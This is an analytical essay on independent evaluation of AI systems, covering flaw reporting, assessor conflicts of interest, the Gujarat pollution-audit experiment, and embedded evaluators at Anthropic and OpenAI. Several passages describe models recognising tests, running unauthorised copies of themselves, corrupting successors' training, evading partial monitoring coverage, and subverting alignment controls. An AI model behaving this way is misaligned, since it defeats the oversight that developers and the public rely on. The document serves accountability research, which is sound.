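A researcher who finds a flaw also needs to know whom to tell. In traditional software, the finder usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop, describes a less settled practice in AI. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that the usual process was to write a paper and post it online. It wasn't clear whether to warn only the developer of a faulty model or also every business that had built a product on it.

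In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) adapt the software process for disclosing vulnerabilities. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. Under their proposal, developers would publish a fuller description of what each model is for, and an adjudication process would handle disputes over whether a report describes a real flaw.

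This definition lets the developer avoid responsibility for some failures. If the chatbot's maker writes that the product is "not for emergencies", it can say that a missed heart attack is outside the scope, even if thousands of people use the chatbot in emergencies. The framework allows the scope to change as common uses emerge, which is meant to prevent this, but somebody would have to make the company accept the change.

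*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Many researchers did not know that the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers seldom appeared to pass reports on to competitors, which is especially harmful when one trick works on several companies' models, because the finder has to fill in a different form for each.

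FLARE-AI is the researchers' attempt to replace this with a single form. It accepts any kind of flaw and requires only six answers, though a reporter can fill in up to 30 fields. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form refers the reporter to the proper authorities, because even submitting the evidence may be illegal. The reporter can then download the report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, which makes it a less attractive target for hackers looking for unrepaired flaws.

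The team consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and some of the organisations involved have agreed to receive reports through the form. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, which helped the team fix confusing questions. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it can't make a company act on a report.

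### A legal right to data in Europe

Testing from outside shows how a product answers the researcher's questions, but not what millions of other people ask it or what they do next. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of this information. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must give approved researchers data for studying "systemic risks", which include threats to public health, elections and children.

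Researchers apply to a national regulator, not to the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. A separate provision covers public data, and researchers at non-profits can use it too.

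Article 40 applies to AI products only indirectly. A researcher could probably use it to study the AI summaries in a designated search engine, or a chatbot built into a designated social network, because these are part of the service. It covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine. The medical chatbot almost certainly has too few users to be designated. The law is even less likely to cover a model that a hospital uses through a developer's programming interface, however many patients the model affects.

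### How neutral universities are

The Linux Foundation described academic neutrality as the source of universities' credibility. If universities follow the public interest and companies follow profit, they should study noticeably different things. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among the 9,439 generative AI papers they collected from January 2020 to March 2025.

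The universities published more papers than the companies, but the companies' papers received more citations. After dividing the credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues counted 3,578 university papers on generative AI, with an average of 22 citations, and 1,527 company papers, with an average of 78. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the top four universities combined. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

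Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on risks that appear once people use a system, such as medical errors, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' covered these risks. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation, compared with the companies' 8, and were nearly alone in studying bias. Neither group had a paper on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

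These percentages are rough because the search matched only certain words in titles and abstracts. For medicine these included "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients and their doctors. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, since the same search was used for both. Citations measure influence, not quality, and the sample omits universities outside the United States, including York.

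A lack of data probably explains part of this. Companies hold the records of users' conversations with their chatbots, and academics mostly have to work with old or partial collections. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited, privacy-protected samples of these records, giving accredited auditors more access, and letting regulators demand anything they need.

Academics also have far less computing power than AI companies. Stanford's shared research cluster, Marlowe, opened with 248 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, roughly 1,400 times as many. The largest companies have bought many more chips since.

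The computing gap limits academics most on the questions about frontier models that have the least independent evidence. A university can't train a frontier model several times to see which step led it to deceive people, and it may struggle to pay for the hundreds of long runs needed to test an AI agent. Some research needs far less computing. Buolamwini and Gebru needed 1,270 photographs and three ordinary accounts, and a team with a similar budget could test the medical chatbot thoroughly.

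Many academics close the gap with help from the companies they study. Developers offer free or discounted use of their models, and OpenAI has supported Stanford's work on a widely used set of language-model tests. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. Strauss and colleagues found that companies and universities wrote surprisingly few papers together, but noted that experts constantly move between them. A doctoral student who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to embarrass it, but finding a significant flaw in Claude might also help the student get hired.

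Company-funded findings can still be correct. Gebru worked for Microsoft, whose product made the fewest errors in the first Gender Shades test, and this could raise suspicions of bias. But the audit also published an error rate of 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, and anyone who doubted the ranking could rebuild the benchmark and check. An open method protects against bias better than a university affiliation does. It is also more practical than requiring researchers with no connection to the industry, because there may not be enough of them.

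Publicly funded computing would reduce dependence on companies. The United States has a pilot programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which shares computing and other resources with researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest it could also help choose a network of universities and non-profits, including institutions abroad, to approve safety research. But AI developers supply some of the programme's credits. If a developer can withdraw those credits after an unwelcome finding, researchers still rely on its goodwill. To prevent this, the government would need to buy the access itself or secure the donations through multi-year contracts.

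## What keeps an assessor independent

A company that invites an assessor has more ways to influence the result than a donor of computing credits does. It usually chooses the assessor and may also pay for the assessment. It decides what the assessor can see, negotiates over what the assessor can publish, and can offer more work or a job afterwards. Any of these can bias a report even if everyone involved is honest.

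### How a company can sway an honest assessor

Suppose the maker of the medical chatbot could hire any of five competent firms to estimate how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice, and the true rate is 5 per cent. The firms use different methods, so their estimates scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the maker picks a firm at random, the expected estimate is 5 per cent. If it knows from past work which firm is the most lenient and hires that one, the public can expect an estimate of about 3.8 per cent, even though the firm reports exactly what it found. This is because the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

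Payment can also subtly weaken an assessor's independence. An assessor that earns half its income from one developer may give that developer the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result. A fee that is too low also benefits the developer, because the assessor will skip slow work, such as reading transcripts by hand, that might reveal problems. Developers can also provide support other than cash. METR discloses on its website that companies it works with have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

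Access matters most to assessors that specialise in frontier models, because they can't do their work without it. An assessor writing this year's report knows that the company can reduce or withdraw access next year, so the assessor may feel pressure even if the company never makes a threat.

Companies that control whether reviews of their products are published can distort the public record without changing any review. If ten honest assessors each review a different product and the companies block the four unfavourable reviews, the public sees only the six favourable ones.

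The future work an assessor might hope to get from a developer includes jobs as well as contracts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critique of the field's rules on conflicts of interest, points out from METR's own disclosures that one evaluator on its autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job. The job talks don't show that the evaluator went easy on the company, but readers have no way to check.

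### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's pilot of February and March 2026 is a well-documented case of these pressures, mainly because METR described them itself. It assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all four.

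The companies had no right to approve that public report. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for review and approval. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR said that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", partly because a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. Since approval came after the private reports, a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn without the public knowing. This option may have mattered even if no company used it, because METR had to write each private report knowing that a harsh one could lead the company to withdraw.

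Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its main claims were left out without a note. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was considerably better in this respect because it included a table of withheld evidence.

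METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that this affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Any careful assessor would drop a claim it couldn't defend. But if it is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, its report will be too favorable, even if every sentence in it is true. The Gender Shades audit probably owed some of its effect to naming competitors side by side, and METR gave up that kind of pressure by avoiding comparisons.

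METR stands by its conclusions and wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right as long as companies can refuse to take part.

### The experiment in Gujarat

METR's account shows that the pressures exist but not how much they change a report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence on that. It reports a two-year randomised experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator.

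Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

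The sample consisted of 473 plants. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
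- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

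Under the new system that figure fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so better firms replacing worse ones can't explain the improvement.

The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. But the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the average fall also depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11.

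The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant can bribe a well-paid auditor. Repeat measurements are less effective if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

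### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The basic finding about incentives probably does, since nothing about it is specific to pollution. An honest AI assessor has the same reasons as a Gujarati auditor to keep a client happy. Gujarat's old audit system had certification, rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, all of which people now propose for AI. It still produced false reports because the plants chose and paid their auditors.

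Random assignment is harder when there are few assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified to do much the same job. Far fewer bodies can test a frontier model, and a random draw might send a team of cybersecurity specialists to assess a biological risk. Assessors would also keep meeting the same companies, so they would still have a reason to stay on good terms with every company.

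Repeat checks also deter falsification less when an assessor does fewer assessments. If each audit has an independent 20 per cent chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked. An AI assessor that falsifies three has a 49 per cent chance. An overseer could recheck every assessment, but would need more of the experts who are already scarce.

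The larger difficulty is that some of an assessor's judgments have no known right answer to check them against. Two laboratories measuring the same pollutant should get similar results, but two good AI assessors may disagree about whether humans could lose control of a model. If a fund paid assessors for matching a second assessor, they would learn to predict that assessor's opinion and would earn the least for their most original findings. A second team could still repeat the parts that have a definite answer by rerunning tests on a saved copy of the model, regrading a sample of transcripts, and comparing the company's records with the assessor's description of them.

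Repeat checks would also miss some of what METR admitted. The Gujarati auditors reported false numbers, which a second measurement exposes. An assessor that leaves out a marginal unflattering claim has reported nothing false, so a second team would have to judge whether the claim belonged in the report.

Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, whereas an AI company that takes part in audits voluntarily can refuse an auditor it didn't choose.

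### Rules that leave the company in charge

The remedies proposed for AI differ in how much control they take away from the company.

| Remedy | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Check on the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and cooling-off periods | Usually the company | Often the company | Readers can see conflicts of interest |
| AEF-1, a voluntary standard | Usually the company | The company may, but not for a particular result | A published checklist |
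| Pooled fund | The fund | The fund, mostly from company contributions | Eligibility rules and rotation |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Industry fees | Accreditation under government oversight |
| Auditor of auditors | The company, unless another rule changes this | The company, unless another rule changes this | Inspections, repeat audits, fines and loss of accreditation |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard and should come first, because many assessors don't yet do it. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, found that most reports omitted important context such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of these conflicts, and cooling-off periods for people who move between a company and an auditor in either direction. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding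 shares in the company they audit.

These rules are hard to apply in a small field. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, and may own shares in it that they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often limit any one client to 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. An AI auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay for audits.

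AEF-1 turns some of these ideas into a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as "a standard and checklist" for third-party evaluations. Under AEF-1, the company must not control the evaluator financially or organisationally, and payment can't depend on the results. Evaluators choose their own methods and disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard also covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication.

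Bak-Coleman found several gaps in the AEF-1 checklist. Its question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor does not cover someone who left last month or has a job offer. For example, one contributor to METR's pilot had recently left OpenAI, but this did not appear in the report's checklist. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

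AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter and opposes using evaluators that any frontier company owns or governs.

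Most of these gaps look easy to close. The Forum could add a question about the past four years and another about job talks, and could stop people with a serious conflict from deciding the conclusions. American heart associations have a similar rule for their medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that discloses its hope of being invited back by the company will still have that hope.

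### Taking the choice away from the company

A pooled fund would break the direct financial link between AI developers and their assessors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) bases its model on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and this association became the first TÜV.

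Under one proposal, each leading AI company would pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. The proposal estimates this at $10 million to $50 million per company and compares it to the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

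The fund would stop a single company from rewarding a friendly assessor, but the assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole. Companies could cut their contributions if they disliked the results. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should convene the founding members and provide the initial money, so the fund would need strong protection from its founders. The comparison with boilers is also imperfect because the first TÜV insured the boilers it inspected, so a careless inspection could cost its members money. An AI fund that only paid for assessments would lose nothing when an assessor missed a danger. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to reward well-assessed companies eventually, but acknowledge that AI risks are hard to insure.

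*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, support them with fees from companies that opt in, and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning them to audits. This combines two important parts of the Gujarat package, outside assignment and central funding. The clearinghouse should probably draw at random from only the auditors qualified for each job.

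The opt-in fees are a weakness because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason not to opt in. The system is also vulnerable to political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is partly why they want private auditors to do the assessments. But an administration friendly to one developer could also put pressure on the clearinghouse that assigns those auditors.

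### Who audits the auditors

Somebody also needs to check that assessors do good work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors, though Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

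The AI version of the board would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want many of the board's members to come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep the industry from capturing it. They also suggest that several governments could appoint and remove members, so that no single government captures the board.

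Overseeing assessors would address bad work better than bad incentives. Duflo and colleagues note that the American reform gave auditors an overseer but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of doing so. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. In 2013 the researchers knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

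The Gujarat results therefore favour having both an overseer and a fund or clearinghouse. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to having clients pay assessors. In September, the Federation of American Scientists still described third-party AI assessments as the work of vendors that the companies had selected.

None of these bodies could guarantee access by itself. A fund can assign an assessor to a company, but the company might then give the assessor three days and no documents. The fund could publish that fact, or companies could sign a contract in advance that sets minimum access for any assessor the fund sends, though a company that had not signed could still refuse.

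### The dispute over effective altruism

Changing who pays also does little to reduce influence from friendships and shared beliefs. In September 2026 Curi reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to the companies and to effective altruism. Many members of that movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

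Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader charge in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, arguing that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruists, and that the same people appear repeatedly on their boards and staff. Some critics share the movement's fear of human extinction. One of them argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* that the safety community's work on evaluations ended up helping AI companies.

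METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judging what models can do. These points explain why the ties exist and are a good reason not to ban everyone who has them, but readers still need to know about a marriage or a recent job when they weigh a report.

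The critics also accuse evaluators of two opposite biases. An evaluator with friends at a company might be too gentle with it, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might see danger in ambiguous evidence. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, because the same person could exaggerate the risk from AI in general and be too trusting of a company whose staff share that worry.

Shared beliefs also make agreement between evaluators less informative. Suppose n evaluators estimate the same risk with errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is ρ. Their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. A sixth evaluator from the same circle would add less than 0.05 to this figure, while an equally accurate one whose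 errors were unrelated to the others' would add 1 if the estimates were weighted properly. Such a person is hard to find, because most people who know enough to be as accurate learned the subject in the same few places.

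## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can use company equipment and question staff. METR's investigators had already spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in, but only to reconstruct that incident. An embedded evaluator stays for weeks or months and can look for problems nobody has noticed yet. In the fullest version of this arrangement, the evaluator sees roughly what the company's own safety staff see.

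### The pledges and the open letter

The idea caught on because of that summer's incidents. Cotra wrote in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Some researchers and industry leaders had also come to believe that the danger of losing control of AI justified slowing development more generally. If a company promises to slow down, someone outside it has to confirm that it has, and evaluators were the obvious candidates.

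Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in a September essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators, but in social media posts, which commit their companies to very little.

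Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the accord as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the pledge is much weaker than Altman's promise, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who reads a few documents and never enters the building.

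On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedding, with more than 100 signatories. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Buolamwini, Reich and Brundage. The letter sets out five minimum conditions:

1. Independence. The evaluator controls its own report, and discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs it, does other significant business with it, or makes payment depend on what it finds.
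2. Differing views. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Transparency. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
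4. Protection from retaliation. The company does not punish an evaluator for unflattering findings, and the evaluator can be confident that its funding will survive them.
5. Access. Evaluators see what the company's senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

People from Transluce, METR and SecureBio signed too, in a personal capacity. These organisations do the kind of work the letter describes, so their staff stand to benefit from generous terms for evaluators.

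### Why Apollo wants to test earlier

At the end of September, Apollo Research argued on technical grounds for embedding evaluators inside AI companies. Outside evaluators had usually received only the final version of a model, but the behaviour behind incidents like the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Apollo argues that no test of the finished model could have caught this behaviour, and gives three reasons why such tests come too late.

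Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. A misaligned model could do serious damage in that period, for example by running an unauthorized copy of itself or corrupting the training of its successor. An evaluator who arrives shortly before release would find out about the damage only afterwards, if at all.

Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures. Suppose a monitoring system catches 99 per cent of the dangerous actions it monitors, but the company has connected it to only 80 per cent of the places where the company's models run. If dangerous actions are equally common everywhere, the system catches about 79 per cent of them (0.99 × 0.80), but an evaluator who tested only the monitoring system would report 99 per cent.

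Apollo's last reason is that models can recognise tests. Embedded evaluators face this problem too, but they can read records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, when nobody was testing it.

The argument about internal use makes a convincing case for earlier access, though a company could give that access remotely. The argument about procedures is a better case for embedding, because an evaluator can't find the unmonitored 20 per cent without seeing the company's systems and asking the people who run them. But being inside doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will notice problems. Anthropic's own staff missed three break-ins by their models for months. Apollo also had something to gain, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and signed an agreement with OpenAI seven weeks later.

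### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people from METR had received company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. They can use roughly the same tools and systems as the company's in-house risk assessors.

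METR can publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to redact material that falls into categories of sensitive information agreed beforehand. Anthropic decides what belongs in each category, so METR's freedom to publish depends partly on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories.

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who has seen all of it can tell the public what conclusions the information supports, much as a financial auditor does.

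Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. It was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. At a conference on the day of the announcement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that access was not enough. Reviewers also need suitable expertise and consistent methods, and should test the complete agent. A weak model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one, and an evaluator who tests only the model would miss this.

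The Accenture partnership is harder to reconcile with the letter's first condition. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on the same day as the letter, says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to want leading models to look safe. It also has a lot to lose by falling out with Anthropic over a project this large, although the investment may not count as "other" business under the letter's wording because it is for evaluation.

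### The first results

On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published the first results of its high-access work, an assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic and the companion review. In the review, METR judged that the risk was low but that the early warning threshold may have been crossed. In May, without this access, METR had said only that Anthropic's argument lacked adequate support, so the additional evidence seems to have helped METR form its own view.

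That evidence helped readers much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the best parts. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, which sounds broader than the agreed categories in the October announcement. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to withhold.

By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had worked under older terms with much less access. The comparison is imperfect because the two assessments dealt with different questions, but the pattern makes sense. An evaluator that sees more secrets is more likely to find that its best evidence can't be published. Embedding therefore tends to make evaluators' conclusions better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

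NPR reported that the assessment raised concerns about how close leading companies were to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors without human help.

### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI set out what it wanted from assessors before it chose them, in a document published on 22 September. The document, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, lists four areas for outsiders to examine and seven working principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*).

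OpenAI wants assessors to examine the company's safety cases, which cover training, evaluation, internal use and release. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions of each safety case, and whether training rewards deception. Assessors would also test the safeguards with grey-box access, for example by trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack. Under OpenAI's definition, a safety claim must be specific enough for evidence to test it and must state its assumptions and limits, so it would be more precise than the vague statements Cotra complains about.

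Under the principles, a company would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions. Giving a company time to repair a security flaw is standard practice and protects users. The delay is harder to justify for a finding such as "staff ignored the safety case", because publishing it gives attackers nothing to exploit.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Each has its own task and receives some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on the task.

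| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors aligned and under control | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment | Model internals, which its interpretability researchers analyse with Goodfire's own platform |
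| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents |

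Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Their work covers four claims that OpenAI would like to be able to make: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it.

The claim about internal use shows how much access matters. Suppose Apollo read 30,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempt at subversion. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of attempts would be 3/30,000, or 0.01 per cent. If OpenAI's staff had run ten million sessions, there could still have been about 1,000 attempts. Apollo can do better by starting with behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged and searching for more like it, which an outsider with only a random sample couldn't do. Even then,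 Apollo could not prove that no attempt had ever occurred.

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, such as looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation rather than an outside check.

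### What the assessors at OpenAI can publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three questions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined. The rule guards against publishing gossip and honest mistakes, but it is most restrictive when a company has kept no record of a problem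 and a conversation may be the only way to find out about it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site from early December. They can request more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions of non-public information. It will give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

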